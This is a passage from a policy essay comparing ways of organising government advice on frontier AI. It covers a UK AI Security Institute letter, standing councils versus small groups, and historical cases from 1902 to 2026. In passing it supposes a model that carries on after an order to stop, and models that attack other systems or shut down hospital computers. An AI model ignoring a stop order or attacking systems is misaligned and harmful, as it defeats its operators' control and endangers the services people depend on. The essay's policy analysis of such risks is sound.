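Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, acted on the letter within a day. On Monday 30 November he read its conclusion, including the words about uncertainty, to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. He asked AISI to publish the letter that afternoon. The same day he announced an AI Cabinet Committee that he would chair, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

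Burnham proposed four "guardrails" for an international agreement. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors. He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on these lines during Britain's presidency in 2027. He told AISI to publish details of new international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami.

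None of this obliges an AI company to do anything. Burnham asked developers to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with testing, and AISI's planned industry standards are voluntary. The only delay to a model that day came from Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would postpone the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to strengthen the model's safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

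It is hard to tell how much difference the letter made. Burnham had already spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, on the Saturday, the day before the letter was dated. Prime ministers do not usually plan a cabinet committee and a G20 agenda in a day, so he had probably settled on much of his response and wanted scientific support for it. That is still a legitimate use of advisers. Publishing the letter also let outsiders check his claims against it. His office warned of a "dangerous tipping point" in its press release and left out the directors' statement that they were highly uncertain, but anyone could find that statement in the letter.

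### An adviser's place in government

AISI began as a prime minister's initiative. Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street in 2023, and later recalled that the pace of progress had surprised even them, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That November, he turned his existing Frontier AI Taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The government gave the institute its present name in 2025.

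On its website, the AI Security Institute describes itself as "a startup in the government" but says it is formally a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its directors therefore work for a secretary of state, which does not guarantee them access to the prime minister. For a time, Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, so she oversaw the institute's technical work and could also explain the results to the prime minister, who had to act on them.

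Leung gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would become the institute's vice-chair and Security Advisor to the prime minister's AI Taskforce, which leads the government's wider work on AI risks. She would also hold a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The Cabinet Office promised a new adviser to the prime minister "in due course" but did not explain whom the taskforce's security adviser would report to. Leung can still give advice, but with a part-time fellowship elsewhere she is less likely to be in the building when a warning arrives. The letter of 29 November is some reassurance that the institute can reach the prime minister without her in her old post.

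The letter also made AISI an adviser as well as a technical evaluator. When the institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, the government stressed that the report was "not intended to make policy recommendations" (DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). A year later, its directors were giving the prime minister their judgement of where the whole field was heading. AISI also now has a budget to defend, which gives it some reason to find the dangers it tests for, just as an air force has some reason to find enemy bombers. The government's latest Budget put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

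Scientific advisers may also think about their next job. A UK parliamentary committee wrote to ministers with concerns that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister who still chairs a government research agency, was taking up a global lobbying role. There is no suggestion that the prospect affected his advice. But AI companies pay far more than governments do, so today's advisers have more to gain from pleasing a future employer than Killian's professors did.

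### What happened to SAGE in the pandemic

In an emergency, the British government can call on the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), whose members change with the problem. The government's chief scientific adviser normally chairs it and takes its conclusions to ministers. SAGE first met about the new coronavirus on 22 January 2020, so ministers had access to scientific advice two months before the first national lockdown.

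In a November 2025 report on the UK government's central decisions during the pandemic, Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, found that SAGE had produced good scientific advice very quickly. She also found that ministers had limited its value by failing to set clear objectives. Scientists can model how closing schools would affect infections, but they need a minister to tell them whether the aim is to keep hospitals from being overwhelmed or to keep infections as low as possible, because the two aims call for different advice.

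Hallett called February 2020 a lost month. Using modelling, she concluded that locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by about 23,000. The scientists bore some of the responsibility. She found that "behavioural fatigue", the idea that people would tire of restrictions if they began too soon, had no basis in behavioural science and did harm when the government needed to act faster. Her earlier report, on the years before the pandemic, found that ministers heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and that groupthink often weakened the advice.

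Access did not guarantee influence either. In September 2020 SAGE recommended a short lockdown to stop a second wave. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, did not impose a lockdown until November. Hallett thought earlier action might have made the November lockdown shorter, less severe or even unnecessary.

AISI has one clear advantage over SAGE: its staff test models every day and would not need to assemble first, whereas SAGE relied heavily on academics who did the work on top of their normal jobs. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre are working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which could spread more quickly and widely than the emergencies that governments usually plan for. But the failure over objectives could easily happen again. If a widely used model began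 to attack other systems, its operators might have to switch it off for everyone, including hospitals. AISI could estimate the danger of leaving it on, but Burnham would have to decide how much disruption to accept, and he would do better to think about that beforehand.

### Political responsibility and military knowledge

Critics of scientific advice point out that scientists do not bear the political consequences. An adviser who recommends a halt to training won't lose an election if a rival country pulls ahead. Scientists also disagree about policy as well as science. Edward Teller campaigned for the hydrogen bomb after the Atomic Energy Commission's own scientific advisers had opposed it. A president who chooses one physicist's advice over another's may therefore be choosing a policy without realising it.

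The usual reply, that advisers advise and ministers decide, works only if ministers admit that they are deciding. During the pandemic, British ministers often claimed to be "following the science", which made it hard to see where the scientists' judgement ended and the ministers' began. Burnham set a better example by publishing AISI's letter, because voters can see what his advisers told him and judge his response.

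Parliament is supposed to provide the rest of the accountability. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, promised in 2025 to keep both Houses informed about the institute's work (Kyle, in *Letter AI Security Institute*), but the practice has been patchier. In September 2026 a committee complained, in a letter published by the UK Parliament, that its July request to meet AISI had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI had then offered a date during the recess, when its members were unavailable.

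Civilian scientists' lack of military knowledge is a more serious objection. An AISI researcher can find out whether a model breaks into a test network, but it takes people who have served at sea to judge whether a hostile navy could use that skill to blind a warship, and what the ship's captain would do next. This was less of a problem for Killian's panel, because many of its scientists had worked on radar or the atomic bomb during the Second World War, and its steering committee included James Doolittle, a retired general with a doctorate in aeronautics. Few of today's AI researchers have comparable experience.

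Civilian institutions can gain some military expertise through links with defence and intelligence agencies. Under the plan in DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, AISI works with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's interim director in mid-2026, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. These links give AISI a decent understanding of cyber operations and weapons science. They are less help in providing a commander's judgement, so a prime minister deciding whether to let the armed forces use a model would be unwise to ask AISI alone.

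## The case for a standing council of ministers, military chiefs and scientists

Supporters of a standing council think that governments make bad decisions when the prime minister asks AISI, the generals and the Treasury for advice separately and compares their replies, even though this is the simplest way to avoid relying on AISI alone. Each adviser writes from assumptions that nobody else has checked, and the prime minister, who has less time than any of them, has to find the contradictions. A council would make the advisers argue with one another in front of the prime minister.

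Suppose an American company offers Britain a model that is very good at finding flaws in power station software. The Chief of the Defence Staff wants it for the armed forces. The energy secretary wants the flaws repaired before an enemy finds them, the Chancellor hopes the company will build data centres in Britain, and AISI has found that the model sometimes carries on after an order to stop. Each could send the prime minister a sensible paper, but the defence paper might assume that operators can switch the model off, and AISI's scientists, who know otherwise, might never see it. If they all met in a council, the scientists could quickly correct the mistake.

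A model that helps a bank repair its software can also help a spy break into it, so a decision to restrict the model is military, economic and scientific at once. Most weapons, such as tanks, don't need a joint council because they have little use outside the military.

Incidents cross departments too. In late November 2026 somebody attacked the computers of the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays Britain's pensions and benefits. Burnham told MPs that the speed and nature of the attack indicated the use of AI tools, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. Officials took services offline as a precaution, payments continued, and there was no evidence that the attackers had taken personal data. The Prime Minister's Office announced an investigation into the cause, an expert-led review of the lessons and a rapid check of every department's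 cyber defences. Ministers may not know at first whether criminals or a foreign state are behind an attack like this, and so whether they most need the police, the intelligence agencies or the armed forces.

Supporters also want the council to be set up, with its own staff, before an emergency. People who first meet in a crisis spend the early hours finding out who knows what. A permanent staff can notice months before a crisis that two departments' plans conflict, and put both on the same agenda. Britain built a council of this kind more than 120 years ago, and it influenced most later ones.

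### The Committee of Imperial Defence

British failures in the Boer War of 1899 to 1902 convinced many politicians that nobody was planning for the defence of the empire as a whole. In December 1902 Arthur Balfour's government created the Committee of Imperial Defence. Its members included the professional heads of the navy and the army alongside the ministers responsible for both services, whereas earlier cabinet committees on defence had heard officers only as witnesses, if at all.

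A review led by Lord Esher, an influential courtier who held no ministerial office, recommended a permanent staff for Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence, and the government set up a secretariat in May 1904. The same reform made the prime minister the committee's only fixed member. He invited the ministers, officers and experts needed for each subject.

The secretary and the few officers on loan from the services mattered because the Cabinet itself kept no minutes until December 1916, and ministers could leave a meeting with different ideas of what they had agreed. The committee had agendas, printed papers and a written record, which a new government inherited from its predecessor.

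The committee only advised. Ministers answered to Parliament for the navy and the army, and they could hardly do so if a committee with admirals on it could give orders to their departments. Its advisory role also let ministers from Canada or Australia attend without committing their own governments. But departments could ignore the committee. Sir John Fisher, for example, who was First Sea Lord (the navy's professional head) from 1904 to 1910, kept the navy's war plans largely to himself.

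### Two plans for one army

In July 1911 Germany sent a gunboat to Agadir in Morocco, where France was extending its control, and a European war looked possible. The British prime minister, Herbert Asquith, called the Committee of Imperial Defence together on 23 August to hear how the army and the navy intended to fight it.

Brigadier-General Henry Wilson, who ran the army's war planning, spoke first. He wanted to send six infantry divisions and a cavalry division to France as soon as war began and place them on the left of the French line. He expected the French and German forces on that front to be so evenly matched that the British could tip the balance. He had worked out much of the detail with the French staff, down to railway timetables.

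Admiral Sir Arthur Wilson, the First Sea Lord (no relation to Henry Wilson), then presented a different plan. The navy would blockade Germany's North Sea coast at close range, seize islands there and land troops to tie down German soldiers. Britain did not have enough soldiers for both plans. He needed part of the same army for these landings and opposed sending it to France. Henry Wilson's plan relied on the navy to get his divisions safely across the Channel, but the Admiralty had made no firm arrangements for the crossing.

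The heads of both services had been meeting on the committee for almost nine years by then. In 1909 one of its sub-committees had examined sending an army to France and had left the choice to the government of the day. So even with a standing council and a secretariat, the two services had been able to prepare incompatible plans until a crisis made the prime minister ask about them.

The committee took no formal decision on 23 August, but Asquith decided against the admiral's plan, telling Richard Haldane, the war secretary, that it was "puerile". Haldane threatened to resign unless the navy acquired a proper planning staff. In October Asquith moved Reginald McKenna, who had defended the Admiralty, to the Home Office and replaced him with Winston Churchill. Churchill soon appointed a successor to Arthur Wilson, and in January 1912 he created a naval war staff.

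Asquith had also chosen not to invite Lord Morley, Lewis Harcourt and other ministers who were likely to object to a war on the continent. They protested when they found out about the meeting, and in November the Cabinet ruled that officers' talks with foreign staffs must not commit Britain to fight, and that officers needed Cabinet approval before discussing joint action. A prime minister who can choose who attends can also choose which arguments to hear, and Burnham has this power over his AI committee.

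On 5 August 1914, the day after Britain declared war, Asquith gathered ministers and generals in an improvised council, where they argued again about where to send the army. The navy's plan for coastal landings was no longer a serious alternative. Four infantry divisions and the cavalry went to France first. Historians disagree about how much the 1911 meeting mattered. Samuel Williamson argued in *The Politics of Grand Strategy* (1969) that it played a large part in Britain's move towards a war on the continent. Nicholas d'Ombrain, in *War Machinery and High Policy* (1973), thought the service departments had already taken over the real planning from the committee.

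D'Ombrain's point is fair, but the meeting did what separate papers had failed to do by letting ministers hear both plans on the same day, with both authors present, three years before they needed either. Ministers were less able to judge which forecasts were right. Henry Wilson greatly overestimated what six divisions could achieve. Churchill, then home secretary, had made one of the best forecasts in a paper he circulated ten days earlier. He predicted that the Germans would drive the French back from the river Meuse by the twentieth day of a war and would be badly stretched by the fortieth, which is roughly what happened in 1914. The committee's design gave Asquith no reason to trust Churchill over Wilson, who had studied the timetables.

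A clash like this could easily occur over AI. A defence ministry might plan to let AI agents protect its networks without waiting for human approval, while civilian officials plan to contain a runaway model by cutting off every agent that runs on it. Both plans are reasonable, but in an emergency the civilians would switch off the military's defences. Two departments could work on these plans for years without noticing the conflict, particularly if one plan is classified.

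### The War Book and the Chiefs of Staff

The secretariat did its most useful work on administrative procedure rather than strategy. Maurice Hankey, a Royal Marines officer, joined it in 1908 and ran it from 1912 to 1938. He and a sub-committee of senior officials compiled the War Book, which set out what every department had to do when war threatened and when it began. It specified who would send each telegram, detain enemy merchant ships, censor the cables and guard the ports. Officials drafted the proclamations in advance. The first edition appeared in 1912, and they kept revising the book.

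When the government ordered the precautionary stage on 29 July 1914, departments followed instructions already written in the War Book. This saved ministers from spending the first days of a war on questions that officials could have answered two years earlier. The War Book still left ministers to decide whether to fight and where to send the army.

Governments could prepare for an AI emergency in much the same way. They could decide now who may order a data centre to disconnect a model, which hospitals would need warning first, who would telephone the developer and who would tell the allies. Much of this work can be done without forecasting when a dangerous model will arrive. It requires a staff with the authority to require departments to respond and enough technical help to check whether a procedure written for last year's models still works.

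After the First World War, the navy and Britain's third service, the Royal Air Force, quarrelled bitterly over who should control the navy's aircraft. A committee under Lord Salisbury looked into the dispute, and in 1923 the government created the Chiefs of Staff Sub-Committee of the Committee of Imperial Defence. The head of each service still advised on his own service, but the three now also had to advise together on defence policy as a whole, so that ministers would hear early about a clash like that of 1911. This gave officers a reason to settle their differences, but also to hide the ones they could not settle, as the American Joint Chiefs later did.

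### The American and British National Security Councils

American officials knew the British committee well by the end of the Second World War. In 1945 Ferdinand Eberstadt, a banker who had helped to run the war economy, recommended a council to coordinate foreign and military policy, and the National Security Act of 1947 created the National Security Council. Its members were the president, the secretaries of State, Defense, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force, and the head of a board that planned for economic mobilisation. No general was a member. Congress gave the council a staff under a civilian executive secretary and told it to advise the president on how to integrate domestic, foreign and military policy. In 1949 Congress removed the three service secretaries, added the vice president and made the Joint Chiefs the council's principal military advisers, a role the Chairman has held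 alone since 1986. Harry Truman worried that the council might limit his authority, and he missed most of its meetings until the Korean War.

The American council's staff still changes as the president wishes. In November 2026 the White House said it would place its cyber policy and operations teams under the National Security Council and a separate Homeland Security Council, though EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring* gave no completion date. The move should bring people who understand cyber attacks closer to the council's work, but Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force is responsible for AI itself.

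David Cameron created Britain's National Security Council in May 2010, the day after he became prime minister, with a national security adviser to run its staff in the Cabinet Office. He wanted ministers to discuss wars and threats regularly and on paper. Only ministers were members. The Chief of the Defence Staff and the intelligence chiefs attended when the prime minister needed them, so Britain's most senior officer had a weaker formal position than the First Sea Lord had in 1902. How often the council meets has also depended on the prime minister. According to the encyclopedia entry *National Security Council (United Kingdom)*, Keir Starmer was reported in September 2024 to have begun the first weekly meetings in years. Since that December, when a political appointee became national security adviser, the deputy advisers have acted as the council's secretary.

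An officer who attends by invitation can speak as freely as a member, but an invitation covers one item on one day, and someone else decides which items have military consequences. That decision is easy for an item on tanks, but an official preparing an agenda on AI and hospital software could reasonably overlook the armed forces, even if the forces run the same model.

### Britain's AI Cabinet Committee

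The committee Burnham announced on 30 November 2026, after AISI's letter, is the closest Britain has come to a standing council for frontier AI. Burnham will chair it, and it is meant to unlock AI's opportunities while managing the technology safely. The Prime Minister's Office named no other members, and its announcement did not mention the National Security Council or the Chief of the Defence Staff, so there is no public evidence that the Chief will attend.

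Cabinet committees are groups of ministers who can take decisions that bind the whole government, and the prime minister chooses their members and subjects, according to the Cabinet Office's *List of Cabinet Committees*. Under these general rules, the AI committee should be able to take binding decisions, a power Balfour withheld from his own committee. Unlike the admirals on Balfour's committee, scientists and officers cannot be members, but they can attend when Burnham invites them.

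It is also unclear whether Burnham plans to include the ministers who deal with security. Starmer had a committee on Digital and Technology, which the Cabinet Office's *List of Cabinet Committees and their membership* (2026) still included in May. Its four members were the prime minister, the Chancellor, the science secretary and the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior minister at the centre of government. Nobody from defence, foreign affairs or the Home Office had a permanent seat. The list published under Burnham omits the committee. If he revives that membership under a new name, the group will suit decisions on public services and growth, but he will need to bring in other ministers before deciding anything about military use or allies.

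Several other committees could already take responsibility for frontier AI. The National Security Council considers defence, national security, foreign policy and resilience. The UK government's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) shows that the council's eight members under Burnham are all ministers and include neither Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, nor Jonathan Reynolds, whose business department has taken over science. Reynolds does sit on the National Security Council (Resilience) with the health and energy secretaries, and Louise Haigh chairs it as First Secretary of State. COBR handles national emergencies.

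If a model began to shut down hospital computers, all four bodies could reasonably claim responsibility for the response. COBR would probably lead on the first day, because it can bring in whoever the emergency requires. The Cabinet Office's *Cabinet Committee List* (2024) and the May 2026 list both stated that officials and outside representatives could attend COBR, but the current list mentions only ministers. The change may only be editorial, since COBR would struggle to work without officials. The government should still decide beforehand which body takes over after COBR, and whether the same people will keep advising it.

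Burnham has not named a secretariat either. The obvious candidate is the prime minister's AI Taskforce, which the government created in July 2026. Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser during the pandemic, chairs it and reports directly to Burnham. The taskforce reports to Narayan, who leads it and attends Cabinet, and to the Cabinet Secretary, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). It works in the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The government said AISI would move there too, which should bring the institute's directors closer to Burnham than they were in the science department.

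Putting the staff, the scientists and the prime minister in one office is an improvement for a council that needs technical advice quickly. But the taskforce's job is to spread AI through public services and produce growth, and the government modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce, which was built to deliver something fast. Officials who spend most of their time promoting AI would also have to prepare papers on whether to restrict it. Hankey's staff had no such conflict, because they were not responsible for building the navy. The staff of the National Security Council would be more cautious and have better links with the armed forces, though they would probably know less about the models. The best answer would be a joint secretariat staffed from both, which would also tell ministers when the two councils were about to discuss the same thing.

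Burnham has not announced what information members will see. Some of what AISI learns is secret or belongs to companies, so ministers may receive only a summary, and their officials may receive less detail. British ministers who disagree with a decision argue in private and then defend it in public. By convention, the Chief of the Defence Staff can take a concern straight to the prime minister. AISI's directors have no equivalent right, although their letter shows that a prime minister who wants their views can obtain and publish them.

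The committee may also not last. The Institute for Government found that the number and form of cabinet committees varied considerably between 2010 and 2026. It also noted that the last Labour government took three months after its election to publish its first list, so the AI committee's membership may stay unknown for some time. LBC reported that Burnham told MPs he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in the Cabinet, though he was now extremely relieved that he had. A future prime minister might also need persuading. The Committee of Imperial Defence had no basis in law either, but it survived until 1939 under prime ministers of three parties, largely because each of them found its staff useful.

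### Germany and access to American models

Friedrich Merz's government approved Germany's National Security Council in August 2025, replacing a committee best known for deciding on arms exports. The chancellor chairs it, a staff in his office prepares its meetings, and its members are ministers, including those for defence, foreign affairs, the interior and finance. It can take final decisions unless the law reserves them for the full cabinet. Officers, intelligence chiefs and outside experts can attend by invitation, so the Bundeswehr's most senior general is in much the same position as his British counterpart. The council meets in secret, and nothing public suggests that these guests have a formal right to record a disagreement.

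On 8 June 2026 the council announced that Germany would set up its own AI Security Institute. In *Getting frontier access*, Grimm argued that institutes like this should not only test models but also win their governments reliable access to the best ones. He found no published evidence that Europe's armed forces or security services had used frontier models in operations. European models lag behind American ones, and he thought that a small, lasting gap would eventually decide a cyber conflict or a war.

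This is a good subject for a council because the ministries concerned want different things. An economics ministry has reasons to buy from Mistral, the French developer, to build up a European industry, while a defence ministry wants whichever model works best. Grimm sided firmly with defence. He wrote that one of Mistral's models cost fourteen times as much as a small OpenAI model that outperformed it, and calculated that $3 billion a year paid to Mistral by three large governments together would equal only 6% of Anthropic's revenue.

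Grimm also addressed the fear of depending on Washington. Britain controls its own nuclear weapons but relies on the United States to maintain the Trident system that carries them. In the same way, he suggested, American companies could run their models on computers inside Germany with no connection to the internet, and update them a few weeks after each release. If the Americans withdrew, Germany would keep a model that slowly went out of date. That is better than losing access overnight, but Germany would need the consent of the American government as well as the company, and Washington had already restricted foreign access to one model that June. Germany would also have to protect its copy from theft by hostile intelligence services. The council announced an institute, but the plan for access is still only Grimm's proposal.

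### Two proposals that leave out the generals

Policy Exchange, a British think tank, proposed a more specialised council in June 2025. Its paper *Government in the Age of Superintelligence* (De Minckwitz, 2025) warned that the state's political and bureaucratic structures did not fit the speed and scale of the technology. The proposed "superintelligence council" would bring together a dedicated AI minister from each department and write rolling five-year and ten-year plans, according to City AM's *Government urged to add AI minister to every department*. An Office for Superintelligence would give expert guidance and audit how well prepared the government was. De Minckwitz modelled this office on the Office for Budget Responsibility, which independently produces the official forecasts for the economy and the public finances.

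The audit office is the better part of the proposal, because ministers would find it harder to claim they were ready for an AI emergency if an outside body had reported that they were not. The problem with the council is that a minister of state is a junior minister, who usually cannot commit a department to spend money or give up a programme, so the hard disagreements would go back to the secretaries of state. Ten-year plans also look ambitious for a technology that changes in months, although the council might still learn something from writing them if it revised them often enough. City AM's account mentions no seat for military chiefs. Narayan was among those who endorsed the report, when he was a backbench MP. He now attends Cabinet as a minister, which puts him in a better position than its author to argue for it.

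The American proposal, *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), called on the United States and its allies to find out what the worst people in the world could do with the most advanced models. Its authors, who had long experience of government, included Philip Zelikow, who had directed the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The work would mean deliberately training some models to be dangerous, under tight security, because companies lack both the motive and the secret intelligence to do it themselves. The paper proposed a joint body that would grow out of the American and British AI institutes, work with companies and keep its distance from regulators.

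They did not propose a council of ministers and generals, and they set aside the question of how the armed forces should use AI. They were reluctant to overturn the decision to let civilian institutes lead, though they expected strain between those institutes and the security agencies. Still, two of their arguments help the case for a council. They held that evaluators should report the risks and that democratic governments should weigh them against the benefits, which requires a forum for doing so. They also advised governments to prepare a "playbook of options" for the approach of recursive self-improvement, which is close to what Hankey did for war. It is hard to see who would keep such a playbook up to date across a dozen departments without a permanent staff.

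The allied part of their design is harder to fit into a national council. Zelikow and his colleagues did not think membership should automatically extend to the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. A British minister might therefore receive test results that came partly from American work and be unable to share them with every colleague on the council. Balfour's committee let visiting ministers listen and advise without binding their governments, and a council on AI could do the same for allies, at least on subjects where everyone present is allowed to see the papers.

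### China's commissions

China appears to bring party leaders and soldiers together at the top, mainly because Xi Jinping heads both the Central National Security Commission, which the Communist Party created in 2013, and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. In March 2023 the party announced a Central Science and Technology Commission, with the science ministry as its staff, whose work includes joining civilian and military research. That May the security commission called for better governance of AI's security risks. The military commission also has its own science and technology body.

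On paper, this arrangement deals with the same subjects as a council of ministers, military chiefs and scientists, but outsiders know too little to say how it works in practice. The party has not published a full list of the security commission's members. Public sources do not show whether the commission has a separate group on frontier AI, whether scientists attend, or which commission would advise Xi on a dangerous model. They also do not explain how findings from the several civilian regulators that AI companies must deal with reach the generals.

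The officers' freedom to disagree is easier to judge. In January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia, the most senior general, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. Earlier purges had already removed other members of the military commission, so Xi and one general were the only members left in good standing. The ministry's stated reasons had nothing to do with AI. But a general who thought Xi was wrong about a new AI model would have good reason to keep quiet, even if he sat on several commissions.

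## The case for a small group around the head of government

In August 1911 Asquith held a meeting on war plans and left out the people likely to object. Some people think leaders should handle frontier AI in much the same way, by consulting a few people they trust in private and then deciding.

Suppose a company tells the White House on a Friday evening that a foreign intelligence service has stolen its newest model. Officials may have only hours to warn the banks. A chief of staff can get five people on a call within minutes, whereas a council of fifteen departments needs papers, and each department will want to approve its own. Five people are also less likely than fifty to leak sensitive information, such as a test result that describes how to break into a power grid, or news of a planned restriction, which could move share prices or tempt a rival company to release its own model early.

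A small group can also settle arguments. Departments that disagree tend to bargain until nobody objects to the text. If the NSA and the Treasury disagreed over whether to reveal a software flaw, a committee of officials might agree to study the question for a month. The president's chief of staff can settle the dispute by telling both what the president wants, because they will believe her.

Another, more resigned argument is that a president will ignore a council he distrusts, so it may be better to find out whom he listens to and make sure those people are well informed.

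### Roosevelt's Top Policy Group

On 9 October 1941 Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran American defence research, told Franklin Roosevelt that British scientists thought an atomic bomb was feasible. Vice President Henry Wallace was the only other person there. Roosevelt told Bush to speed up the research and find out what a bomb would cost, but to come back to him before building anything. He restricted discussion of policy to six people: himself, Wallace, Bush, the chemist James Conant, the war secretary Henry Stimson and General George Marshall, the head of the army. Historians call them the Top Policy Group.

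The United States was not yet at war. Within nine months, on the advice of Bush and Conant, Roosevelt had approved full-scale plants and put the army in charge of building them. A larger group would have struggled to move as fast, and Roosevelt had chosen the members sensibly, including two scientists, a general and the minister responsible for the army.

Roosevelt left out the secretary of state, the navy's leaders and Congress. The group rarely met, and he did not attend when it did, so Bush dealt with him directly. This worked well enough for building the bomb, but less well for deciding what to do afterwards. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed to keep the project secret from the rest of the world and to continue working together after the war. Roosevelt did not tell Bush, Conant or Stimson. He died the following April, and when British officials mentioned the agreement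 in June, the Americans could not find their copy. It turned up years later among the papers of Roosevelt's naval aide, apparently because a clerk had thought the project's code name, Tube Alloys, had something to do with ships.

Harry Truman became vice president in January 1945 but learned the details of the Manhattan Project only after Roosevelt's death made him president, when he would have to decide whether to use the bomb. Soviet spies had been reporting on the project for years by then, so the secrecy had kept Truman in the dark more effectively than Stalin.

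### Attlee's two committees

Clement Attlee, who became British prime minister in July 1945, took atomic policy to a small group of ministers known by its file number, GEN 75, rather than to the full Cabinet. In December 1945 the group approved a reactor to make plutonium. In October 1946 it discussed a plant to enrich uranium. Hugh Dalton, the Chancellor, and Stafford Cripps, the trade minister, thought the country could not afford it. An official who was there recalled that Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, arrived late and insisted on a bomb with a Union Jack on top.

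Attlee formed another group, GEN 163, to decide on the bomb itself, and left out Dalton and Cripps. Six ministers met on 8 January 1947. Lord Portal, a former head of the air force who now ran the production of atomic materials, gave them three options: build no bomb, build one through the normal departments, or build one under special arrangements that would hide the work. They chose the third. Most of the Cabinet did not know, and Parliament found out only in May 1948, when a minister briefly answered a question the government had arranged. Attlee later explained that he did not think some of his colleagues could keep such secrets.

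Patrick Blackett, a physicist on the government's atomic advisory committee, argued in November 1945 that a British bomb would make the country less secure. Attlee dismissed him as a layman in political and military matters, although Blackett had fought at Jutland as a naval officer.

Attlee had serious reasons for wanting a British bomb. Congress had cut off most atomic cooperation with Britain in August 1946, and he could not be sure that the United States would defend Europe. But Margaret Gowing, the official historian of the British project, concluded in *Independence and Deterrence* (1974) that the decision owed more to instinct than to an immediate military threat. Britain tested its bomb successfully in 1952, and governments of both main parties kept the weapon. Dalton and Cripps might well have lost the argument in January 1947, but their colleagues never had to answer their objections.

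### How Washington handled Mythos

Donald Trump's White House has also relied on a few people to handle frontier AI. At the start of his second term, Trump made David Sacks, a venture capitalist, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks was a special government employee, a category for temporary and part-time staff, and left the post when his allotted time ran out, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. He now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. He and Jensen Huang of Nvidia still advise Trump on AI, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026).

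Vice President JD Vance, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles took the lead when Anthropic was about to release Mythos in April 2026, according to Horizon, which compiled its account from press reports. Vance and Bessent questioned the heads of the main AI and technology companies about the security of their models. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos, Bessent called together the chief executives of the largest banks. Wiles joined Bessent in meetings with Anthropic and reportedly pushed for the voluntary framework that Trump later adopted.

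This is good evidence that a small group can act quickly. Bessent could alert the banks the same day because he did not need a committee's agreement, and Wiles was well placed to turn the discussions into policy. It is weaker evidence that the group understood the issue. Horizon's account mentions no general or government scientist in the meetings, and the best-informed people there probably worked for Anthropic. The three may have had independent test results, but Horizon does not mention any, and their advice to Trump is not public.

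A draft of the executive order that followed leaked on 22 May. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) recounts that the White House invited AI executives to a signing and then abruptly called it off. Horizon notes reports that Sacks, who by then had no formal post in the White House, had intervened to delay it. Trump signed the order on 2 June. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, called the signed text nearly identical to the leaked one and referred readers to a legal analysis titled "AI Governance by Phone Call".

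The signed order made few but important changes to the draft. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a covered model before the developer shared it with other partners, and some people in the industry wanted 14. The signed order allows up to 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order also adds the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the testers must consult. In eleven days, somebody persuaded Trump to give up two-thirds of the government's time to study a dangerous model. The order gives no reason for this, and outsiders cannot tell whether any of the people who would do the testing objected.

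### Who does what under the order and NSPM-11

Three days after the order, Trump signed a companion document on the armed forces and intelligence agencies, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The two texts divide most of the work as follows.

| Office | Executive order of 2 June | NSPM-11 of 5 June |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Sets up a clearinghouse to find and repair software flaws with industry; helps to write the classified cyber test | Helps with a joint security strategy |
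| Department of War, including the NSA | Protects military networks; helps to write the test; the NSA Director designates covered models | Revises the rules on autonomous weapons; speeds up buying; writes testing methods with the intelligence chief |
| Homeland Security | Directs civilian agencies to improve their cyber defences; helps to write the test | Helps with the security strategy and a reserve of outside experts |
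| Director of National Intelligence | No task | Gathers intelligence on foreign AI; shares the work on testing and security |
| Commerce | Comments on the test | No task |
| Energy | No task | Applies AI to national security work; helps to plan computing facilities |
| White House science adviser | Comments on the test and on designations | Co-leads the computing plan; reviews the testing methods and security strategy |
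| National Cyber Director | Comments on most of the cyber work and on designations | Reviews the testing methods and security strategy |
| National security adviser | Comments on the directives to civilian agencies | Reviews the security strategy; comments on the expert reserve; receives reports of contract exceptions |
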